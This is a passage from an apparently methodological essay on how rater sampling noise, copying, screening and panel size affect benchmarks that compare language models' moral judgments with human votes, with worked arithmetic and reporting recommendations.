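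GPT-4o mini had the highest published agreement, 65%, and the best models from five other developers scored between 35% and 60%. Even a model that knew the population's views exactly would sometimes fail to match the human class, because a sample of 33 people can easily give 38% when the true share is 42%. If the true shares were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a perfect model giving 60 answers, as these models did, would match the human class on about 83% of dilemmas. But the researchers started from dilemmas that an earlier study had classed as highly ambiguous. If the true shares all fell between 30% and 70%, the ceiling would be about 60%, and GPT-4o mini would already have reached it.

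A score based on the raw shares would avoid this problem by counting a difference between 38% and 42% as four percentage points instead of a complete miss.

### Claims about groups and single cases

A study can have many raters overall but few for the comparison that matters. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, used 400 rules of thumb, such as "It is good to be patient". In the original study, 100 Americans took part, and 50 judged each rule by estimating how many people would agree with it, on a five-option scale from under 1% to over 90%. The researchers counted how many steps each model's answer was from the most common human answer.

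The closest model, Snowflake's Arctic, was off by about half a step with the best prompt. Some of this could be sampling error, even with 50 raters. If 40% of people would choose one option and 35% the next, the less popular option comes out ahead in about a third of samples, so even a perfect model would be off by about a third of a step on average on such a rule. The larger gaps are not sampling error, because adding a table to the prompt that described each option cut GPT-3.5's gap from about 1.8 steps to 0.6 against the same human votes.

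Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models mostly align with younger and wealthier people, but the groups they compare differ greatly in size. Only 11 of the 100 raters were aged 50 to 69, and 11 had incomes of at least $100,000, so each of these groups supplied about five votes per rule. The 56 women supplied about 28. Suppose 60% of a group would choose one option and the rest the next one. A model that correctly predicts the group's favourite option would appear to be off by an average of 0.32 of a step if five people voted and 0.14 if 28 did. Small groups will therefore tend to look further from a model, even if it predicts every group's favourite option equally well.

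This bias fits some of the results. All 11 models were closest to people who had never married and to people without children, the largest groups in their categories. The bias doesn't explain the income result. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, a group of only 15 raters, and the other three were closest to the poorest group. Drawing the same number of votes from every group before comparing them would remove the effect of size.

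The study also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was −0.032 for people and between 0.109 and 0.155 for the models. The human value can't describe agreement among the 50 raters, because alpha can't fall below about −0.02 when 50 people rate every rule. It may instead come from comparing the demographic groups with one another, in which case it includes the noise of the smallest groups. It is weak evidence that people disagree more than models do.

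#### Human shifts in single dilemmas

Sauter and Schirmer varied details of their dilemmas to see whether judgments changed. Making the hostages the reader's own family raised the share of people willing to break the rule by 12.2 points on average. Vivid descriptions of suffering raised it by 10.5 points, and spelling out the good consequences by 8.3. The standard error of each average is at most about 3 points, so people clearly responded to all three changes. The order of the effects is much less certain, because the largest and smallest are only about one and a half standard errors apart. Sauter and Schirmer contrast this order with that of the models, most of which responded most strongly to consequences.

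For a single dilemma, the shift is the difference between the responses of two groups of about 33 people. Its standard error is up to 12 points, as large as the average effect. The researchers correlated these 20 shifts with each model's shifts and found that models that matched people on one kind of change often failed on another. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to differ significantly from zero, and only 3 of the 18 published correlations do. Noisy human shifts would produce roughly this patchy pattern whether or not the models really differ in this way.

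#### Illustrative examples

Papers often support an average result with a few striking cases, but small panels provide the weakest evidence about individual cases. In one of Machidon and colleagues' examples, a truck seller thinks he deserves good publicity from a satisfied customer. All three raters found this reasonable, while Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT did not. Three votes out of three are compatible with any population share above 29%, so most people might side with the models. In another example, a driver refuses to pay a toll because the car is stolen. Two of the three raters called the excuse irrelevant, while the models called it morally wrong. If people were evenly divided between "irrelevant" and other answers, at least two of three raters would choose "irrelevant" half the time.

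Even in the Moral Dilemma Dataset, with 32 votes and 32 model answers on an evenly split story, the human and model shares must differ by about 25 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The GPT models' average gap is right at that threshold, so many of the mismatches on individual stories could be chance.

### How often is the mismatch only sampling error?

Readers can use a published average to limit how much of the gap sampling noise could explain. If a study has K raters per item choosing between two verdicts and reports a mean absolute gap of g, noise in the human votes accounts for at most 1/(4Kg²) of the mean squared gap.

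| Reported mean gap | 5 raters | 10 raters | 32 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | all | all | 78% | 25% |
| 20 points | all | 63% | 20% | 6% |
| 25 points | 80% | 40% | 13% | 4% |
| 30 points | 56% | 28% | 9% | 3% |

*Largest share of the squared gap that the choice of raters could explain, if the model's probabilities are exact (arithmetic).*

These are upper limits. The real share is lower when people mostly agree or when the model's errors vary from item to item. If the study estimates the model's probabilities from M answers, each limit rises by 1/(4Mg²).

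These five studies differ too much in design to give a percentage for the whole field, but they show which comparisons sampling may distort. Sampling explains at most about a quarter of the average mismatch in the Moral Dilemma Dataset and about 4% in Dillion and colleagues' scenarios, so the models' errors there are mostly real. In Machidon and colleagues' verdicts and Sauter and Schirmer's three-class agreement, sampling could account for anything from a small part of the mismatch to nearly all of it. In Galarnyk and colleagues' study, the largest gaps in the whole sample are real, but in groups of about five raters per rule, group size affects the score.

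## Choosing who the raters are and how many to ask

A noise ceiling applies only to the population its raters came from, so a ceiling calculated from Reddit votes may be wrong for Americans, or for adults in general. Researchers should therefore decide whose opinions the model should match before deciding how many people to ask.

### The same stories judged by two groups

Chen and colleagues gathered 54,827 verdicts from Reddit commenters on 135 stories posted between 2013 and April 2020. They then recruited 2,159 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, for an experiment they registered in July 2025. Each participant read two randomly chosen stories from this set and said whether the writer was at fault.

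The experiment was about social influence, but we can also use its tables to compare the two groups. The tables cover two of the four experimental conditions, in which 1,241 of the 2,156 first verdicts (58%) matched the verdict of most Reddit commenters. The average minority on Reddit was 34%, so about 66% would have matched if the participants had split as the commenters did. With 2,156 verdicts, chance would move the percentage by only about 1 point.

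The two groups' splits must therefore differ by at least 8 points on average. The true figure could be much larger, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in this calculation. A model that predicted the Reddit split of every story exactly would still have an average squared error of at least 0.007 against these participants' split, however many of them voted. Using only 32 raters adds about another 0.007 on a story with a 66/34 split.

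Several things could explain the difference. More than five years passed between the Reddit posts and the experiment. Commenters choose which stories to answer and can see what others have written, while participants answered the stories they were given. Commenters also had more verdicts to choose from, which the researchers merged into two. These figures can't show how much each factor contributed, but every one of them is a reason to doubt that Reddit votes represent wider opinion.

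Paid participants are not a sample of the general public. The 2,159 participants here were all fluent in English, and 39% lived in the United States, 24% in South Africa and 12% in the United Kingdom. Each story received about 32 first verdicts, only about four of them from people living in the UK, so a ceiling for British opinion would depend on about four votes per story.

The choice of stories also affects the noise ceiling. Chen and colleagues used only posts with at least 50 verdicts, which excluded about 90% of their source collection, and left out topics such as death, race and sex. They drew 105 of the 135 stories from posts where the minority share was between 30% and 50%. If we treat the Reddit tallies as exact, the squared-error floor with five raters would average about 0.042, the same as for the 70/30 act. A random sample of posts would probably have a lower floor, so a score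 on these stories shouldn't be compared with a ceiling from another set.

### When votes are not independent draws

The formulas for the ceiling assume that each vote is an independent draw from the target population. The next table shows what happens when that assumption fails for five votes on an act that 90% of people accept.

| What happens to the votes | Oracle's squared error | Floor estimated from the votes |
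|---|---|---|
| All five are independent | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Raters copy each other (correlation of 0.2) | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| One person votes twice | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| The researcher misreads 5% of verdicts | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Screening removes half of the dissenters | 0.012 | 0.010 |

*Effect of four problems on a 90/10 act with five votes (arithmetic).*

#### Visible comments

Copying makes the researcher underestimate the noise, as noted earlier, and it makes the vote share less reliable, because a few influential people can swing it. If any two raters' votes on the same item have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the vote share is

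$$\text{Var}(v) = \frac{p(1-p)}{K}\,\bigl(1+(K-1)\rho\bigr)$$

A correlation of 0.2 would arise if each rater had a 45% chance of adopting the verdict of the same prominent comment. At that correlation, the oracle's error would be more than twice the estimated floor, so the ceiling would be much too strict.

Even weak copying among commenters matters when there are many votes. Stories in the Reddit collection have a median of 215 verdicts. If the correlation between verdicts were only 0.02, 215 verdicts would be as informative as about 41 independent ones, and adding more commenters from the same thread could never raise the equivalent number above 50.

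Chen and colleagues tested how much other people's verdicts influence a reader. After participants gave a first verdict, some saw what share of Reddit commenters agreed with them, while a control group labelled the story's topic. Everyone then answered again. Of the people who saw the Reddit split, 8.9% changed their verdict, compared with 3.2% of the control group. People who learned that they were in the minority changed their verdict or became less confident 27% of the time, compared with 8% of the time for people in the majority.

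If all the extra changes had gone towards the majority, they would have moved the average split by less than 6 points. The effect may be larger on a forum, where commenters can read other people's arguments before forming their own opinion. The researchers counted comments rather than Reddit upvotes partly because upvotes tend to pile up on the majority verdict.

The best way to prevent raters from copying each other is to collect their verdicts privately. Where only forum data exist, researchers can calculate the floor separately for the earliest comments, whose authors had fewer verdicts to copy. If the later comments agree with each other much more than the early ones do, copying is a likely cause.

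#### Repeat voters

One person can comment on a case more than once, so the number of comments can overstate the number of raters. If one person supplies two of five votes, the oracle's squared error rises by 40% while the estimated floor falls by 10%, so the ceiling is again too strict. Researchers can fix this by keeping one vote per account, although they can't detect a person with several accounts.

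A person who votes once on each of many items doesn't bias the floor, but the bootstrap has to resample people as well as items. Having many people judge a few items each mostly removes the need to resample people. Chen and colleagues gave each participant only two stories, so no single person's habits could affect the results much.

#### Screening

Removing careless votes gives a better estimate of real opinion, as long as the screening doesn't depend on which verdict a person gave. If researchers remove people for disagreeing with the majority, both numbers in the table fall and the ceiling looks higher, but the remaining votes understate how many people dissent. A model that predicts the true 90% would then score worse than one that predicts 95%.

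The Prolific study used three attention checks and kept everyone who passed at least two, which removed only 12 of the 2,171 people who finished. Speed was a less reliable sign of carelessness. Of the 108 people who finished the whole survey fastest, 52 wrote at least one optional comment, but only 36 of the 108 who spent the least time on the two stories (less than two minutes in total) did. Removing fast participants would probably exclude some careless people, but also some attentive ones.

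#### Misread verdicts

Researchers who use forum data usually have a program find the verdict in each comment. Chen and colleagues searched for the forum's abbreviations. One comment they quote sides with the writer and then criticizes "anyone voting YTA or ESH", the codes for blaming the writer and for blaming everyone. A program that picked up either code would record a verdict against the writer.

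Random misreadings act like careless votes, so they matter most for lopsided items. If the program got 5% of verdicts wrong, an act with 98% approval would appear to have 93% approval, and its floor with five raters would rise from 0.004 to 0.013. This makes the ceiling too low on clear cases, which is easy to miss because it makes models look better than they are. Checking a few hundred comments by hand gives an estimate of the error rate.

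Dropping or merging verdicts also changes what the split means. About 4.5% of the labels in the source collection were requests for more information, and the researchers removed those comments. That is reasonable, but the remaining split describes only people who had reached a verdict. If a model sometimes answers that it needs more information, those answers should be removed too.

### Separating inconsistency from disagreement

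Some raters would change their votes if the researcher asked them again. In the control group, 3.2% of verdicts changed within minutes, although people could presumably remember their first answers. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of sacrificial dilemmas, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint after about a week.

*Disagreement deconvolution* is a correction that tries to remove this inconsistency and leave only the disagreement between people. It assumes that each person has a stable opinion and occasionally gives the opposite answer by mistake. To estimate how often this happens, the researcher asks some people the same question twice, then calculates what the split would be if everyone had given their stable opinion.

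With two verdicts, the simplest version needs only a little algebra. Suppose each answer has a probability f of being the opposite of the person's stable opinion. Two answers from the same person then differ with probability 2f(1 − f), so a change rate of 14% implies that f is about 0.076. If a share s of people have the stable opinion "acceptable", the share who say so is s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f. Solving for s gives

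$$s = \frac{v-f}{1-2f}$$

A 70/30 vote would become about 74/26 after the correction. With a change rate of 3.2%, f is 0.016, and the corrected split would be about 71/29. The correction therefore depends on the time between the two answers, and no interval is obviously right.

The main objection is that the correction can remove real moral uncertainty. Suppose everyone is torn about an act and would call it acceptable on six days out of ten. Asking each person twice would give different answers 48% of the time, which implies that f is 0.4. The formula then turns a 60/40 split into 100/0. An act that everyone found difficult would look like one that everyone accepts, and the correction would penalize a model that predicted 60% acceptance.

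The formula also assumes that people are equally inconsistent on every item. They are probably more consistent about clear cases, so an average rate would be too high for those. With f at 0.076, a 95/5 vote gives a corrected share of 103%, which is impossible. The correction also magnifies sampling error. For the 70/30 act with five raters, the standard deviation would rise from 20 points to 24.

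Whether to correct for raters' inconsistency depends on what the model is supposed to match. If the target is the answer a random person would give on a random day, inconsistency is part of the population split and should stay in. If the target is people's settled opinions, the correction makes more sense, but asking people after they have had time to think would be better. In most studies I would leave the votes uncorrected and separately report how often raters change their answers.

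### How precise is one item's split?

For a single item, the usual 95% margin of error on a vote share is

$$\text{margin} \approx 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

On an evenly split item, the 95% margin of error is about 44 percentage points with 5 raters, 31 with 10, 20 with 25 and 10 with 100. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 385 raters. The formula is rough for only five votes, but a better one would still show large uncertainty. Even the median Reddit story, with 215 verdicts, has a margin of about 7 points if the votes are independent.

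Estimating how people divide on a particular dilemma therefore takes at least 100 raters. Averages over many items need far fewer raters per item, and three sets of results help show how many.

#### Simulated budgets

Pandita and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed number of votes among items to tell two models apart. They fitted Dirichlet priors to real datasets and drew artificial items from those priors. One simulated model matched the population perfectly. The other mixed the population's split with random noise (30% noise in the main results). They tried totals of 100 to 50,000 votes, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and recorded the smallest total at which the difference between the models was statistically significant.

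| Score | Toxic comments | Chatbot safety | Offensive comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 2,500 votes, 1 rater | 1,000 votes, 1 rater | 2,500 votes, 2 raters |
| Total variation | 1,000 votes, 120 raters | 500 votes, 80 raters | 1,000 votes, 140 raters |
| KL divergence | 1,000 votes, 200 raters | 1,000 votes, 300 raters | 1,000 votes, 100 raters |

*Smallest budget that separated the two models, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget, from Pandita and colleagues.*

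They conclude that the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than 10 raters per item. This holds for total variation and nearly holds for KL divergence, but for accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of their five real datasets.

The large numbers of raters also call for some caution because they leave few items. With a thousand votes, 120 raters per item covers only about eight items, and 300 covers three. This works in the simulation because the worse model makes the same kind of mistake on every item. A real model might judge family disputes well and money disputes badly, and three items would be too few to show that. The table also gives the number of raters with the lowest p-value, so a smaller number may have been enough.

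Their confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with 1 to 10 raters per item, although the tests worked best with many more. This is probably because sampling noise hides part of the difference between two models when there are few raters, as it does for absolute difference. Adding raters increases the measured difference faster than it widens the interval around it.

Pandita and colleagues have not checked their results against new data, which they say they could not afford to collect. None of their datasets is about moral judgment. Homan and colleagues, who also study comparisons between models, found that five to ten responses per item were too few for many scores.

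In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a general audience, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend adding items to match the majority vote and adding raters to capture the range of opinion. They say that a total of about 1,000 votes can be enough. They call adding raters the "only way" to capture the full variation in opinion, which is too strong if the researcher wants only the average error, because the corrected squared distance removes sampling noise on average with as few as two raters per item.

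#### Subsamples of 100 real raters

Nie and colleagues collected 100 judgments per item for a dataset called ChaosNLI. Few language datasets have that many raters per item, so researchers can use it to check what a small panel would have missed.

Kohli used 3,113 of its items to train and test a language model. The training runs used the vote splits of 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 raters per item, with 25 runs for each number of raters (five random starting points combined with five random subsamples of the raters). The test compared the model with the votes of all 100 raters on items it had not seen. A model trained only on majority labels had a KL divergence of 0.226, compared with 0.136 for one trained on all 100 votes. Training on ten raters per item gave 87% to 95% of that improvement.

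The correlation between model and rater entropy improved more slowly. It rose from 0.49 with majority labels to 0.64 with all the votes, and it took 20 to 50 raters per item to get close to 0.64. Kohli explains that KL depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few raters can estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the less popular answers. He describes the thresholds as estimates for this setting.

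These numbers are for training a model and don't show that 10 raters are enough for testing one. During training, errors in the vote splits partly cancel out over more than 2,000 items. In a test with three possible answers, the KL floor is about 0.01 with 100 raters, so nearly all of the trained model's 0.136 is real error. With 10 raters, the floor would be about 0.1, almost as large as the error being measured.

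### When few raters on many items is the better purchase

The best way to spend a budget depends on how wrong the model is. Suppose a researcher can afford B votes, gives each item K raters, and averages the corrected squared distance D over the B/K items. Let s be the typical size of the model's error, measured as a root mean square, and suppose the errors follow a bell curve around zero. If all the items are equally divisive, the variance of the average is

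$$\frac{1}{B}\left[\,2s^4K + 4s^2p(1-p) + \frac{2p^2(1-p)^2}{K-1}\right]$$

The first term comes from the choice of items. It grows with K because more raters per item means fewer items, and the model may do unusually well or badly on a small selection. The last term is sampling noise within items, which shrinks as K grows. The middle term depends only on the total budget. The variance is smallest when

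$$K = 1 + \frac{p(1-p)}{s^2}$$

For evenly split items, this gives 5 raters if the model is typically off by 25 points, about 7 if it is off by 20, and 26 if it is off by 10.

| Raters per item | Items | Perfect model | Off by 10 points | Off by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| 25 | 40 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
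| 100 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 |

*Standard error of the average corrected squared distance for 1,000 votes on evenly split items (arithmetic). The real squared errors in the last three columns are 0, 0.01 and 0.04.*

Five raters per item are nearly useless for describing a single dilemma but about right for measuring the average error of a model as inaccurate as those in the Moral Dilemma Dataset. Larger panels help when the model is good and the researcher wants to show that its remaining error is small. For a model that is off by 10 points, 10 to 25 raters work about equally well.

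Having many items also helps with fitting a Dirichlet prior and comparing topics, and it is the better choice for accuracy against the majority.

A larger panel is needed for claims about single dilemmas, for entropy correlations and for comparisons between groups of people. Each group needs its own raters, so comparing four countries with 25 raters from each requires 100 votes per item.

A researcher could combine the two designs by collecting five votes on each of 500 items, then recruiting 95 more raters for 20 of those items. This takes 4,400 votes instead of the 50,000 needed to give every item 100 raters. To check whether five votes are enough for the rest, the researcher can draw five votes from each of the 20 items, estimate the floor, and compare it with the floor calculated from all 100. The 20 items should be picked at random, because choosing those with the closest votes would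 exaggerate how much opinion changes when more people answer.

The number of items each person judges also affects the cost. Chen and colleagues paid £1.95 for a survey that took a median of 14 minutes, most of it spent on training and personality questionnaires. Each participant judged only two stories, so the cost was about £1 per story. They chose two because the fixed parts would have taken up too much of a survey with one story, and three might have tired people. A study without the extra questionnaires could ask each person for more verdicts at the same price, but each person's habits would then affect more items.

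### What to report

Readers can estimate the ceiling themselves if a study reports the following:

- the population the researchers want to describe, how they found the raters, and when the raters answered
- the number of raters on each item, not only the average, and the number of different people in the whole study
- whether raters could see other people's verdicts
- each screening rule and how many people it removed
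- how the researchers extracted, merged or dropped verdicts, with an error rate from a hand-checked sample
- how they chose the items, and whether they used the raters' votes to do it
- the individual votes, with an anonymous code for each rater
- the number of model answers per item, or a statement that the probabilities came directly from the model
- the noise floor or ceiling for the same score, with the method, any prior and an interval
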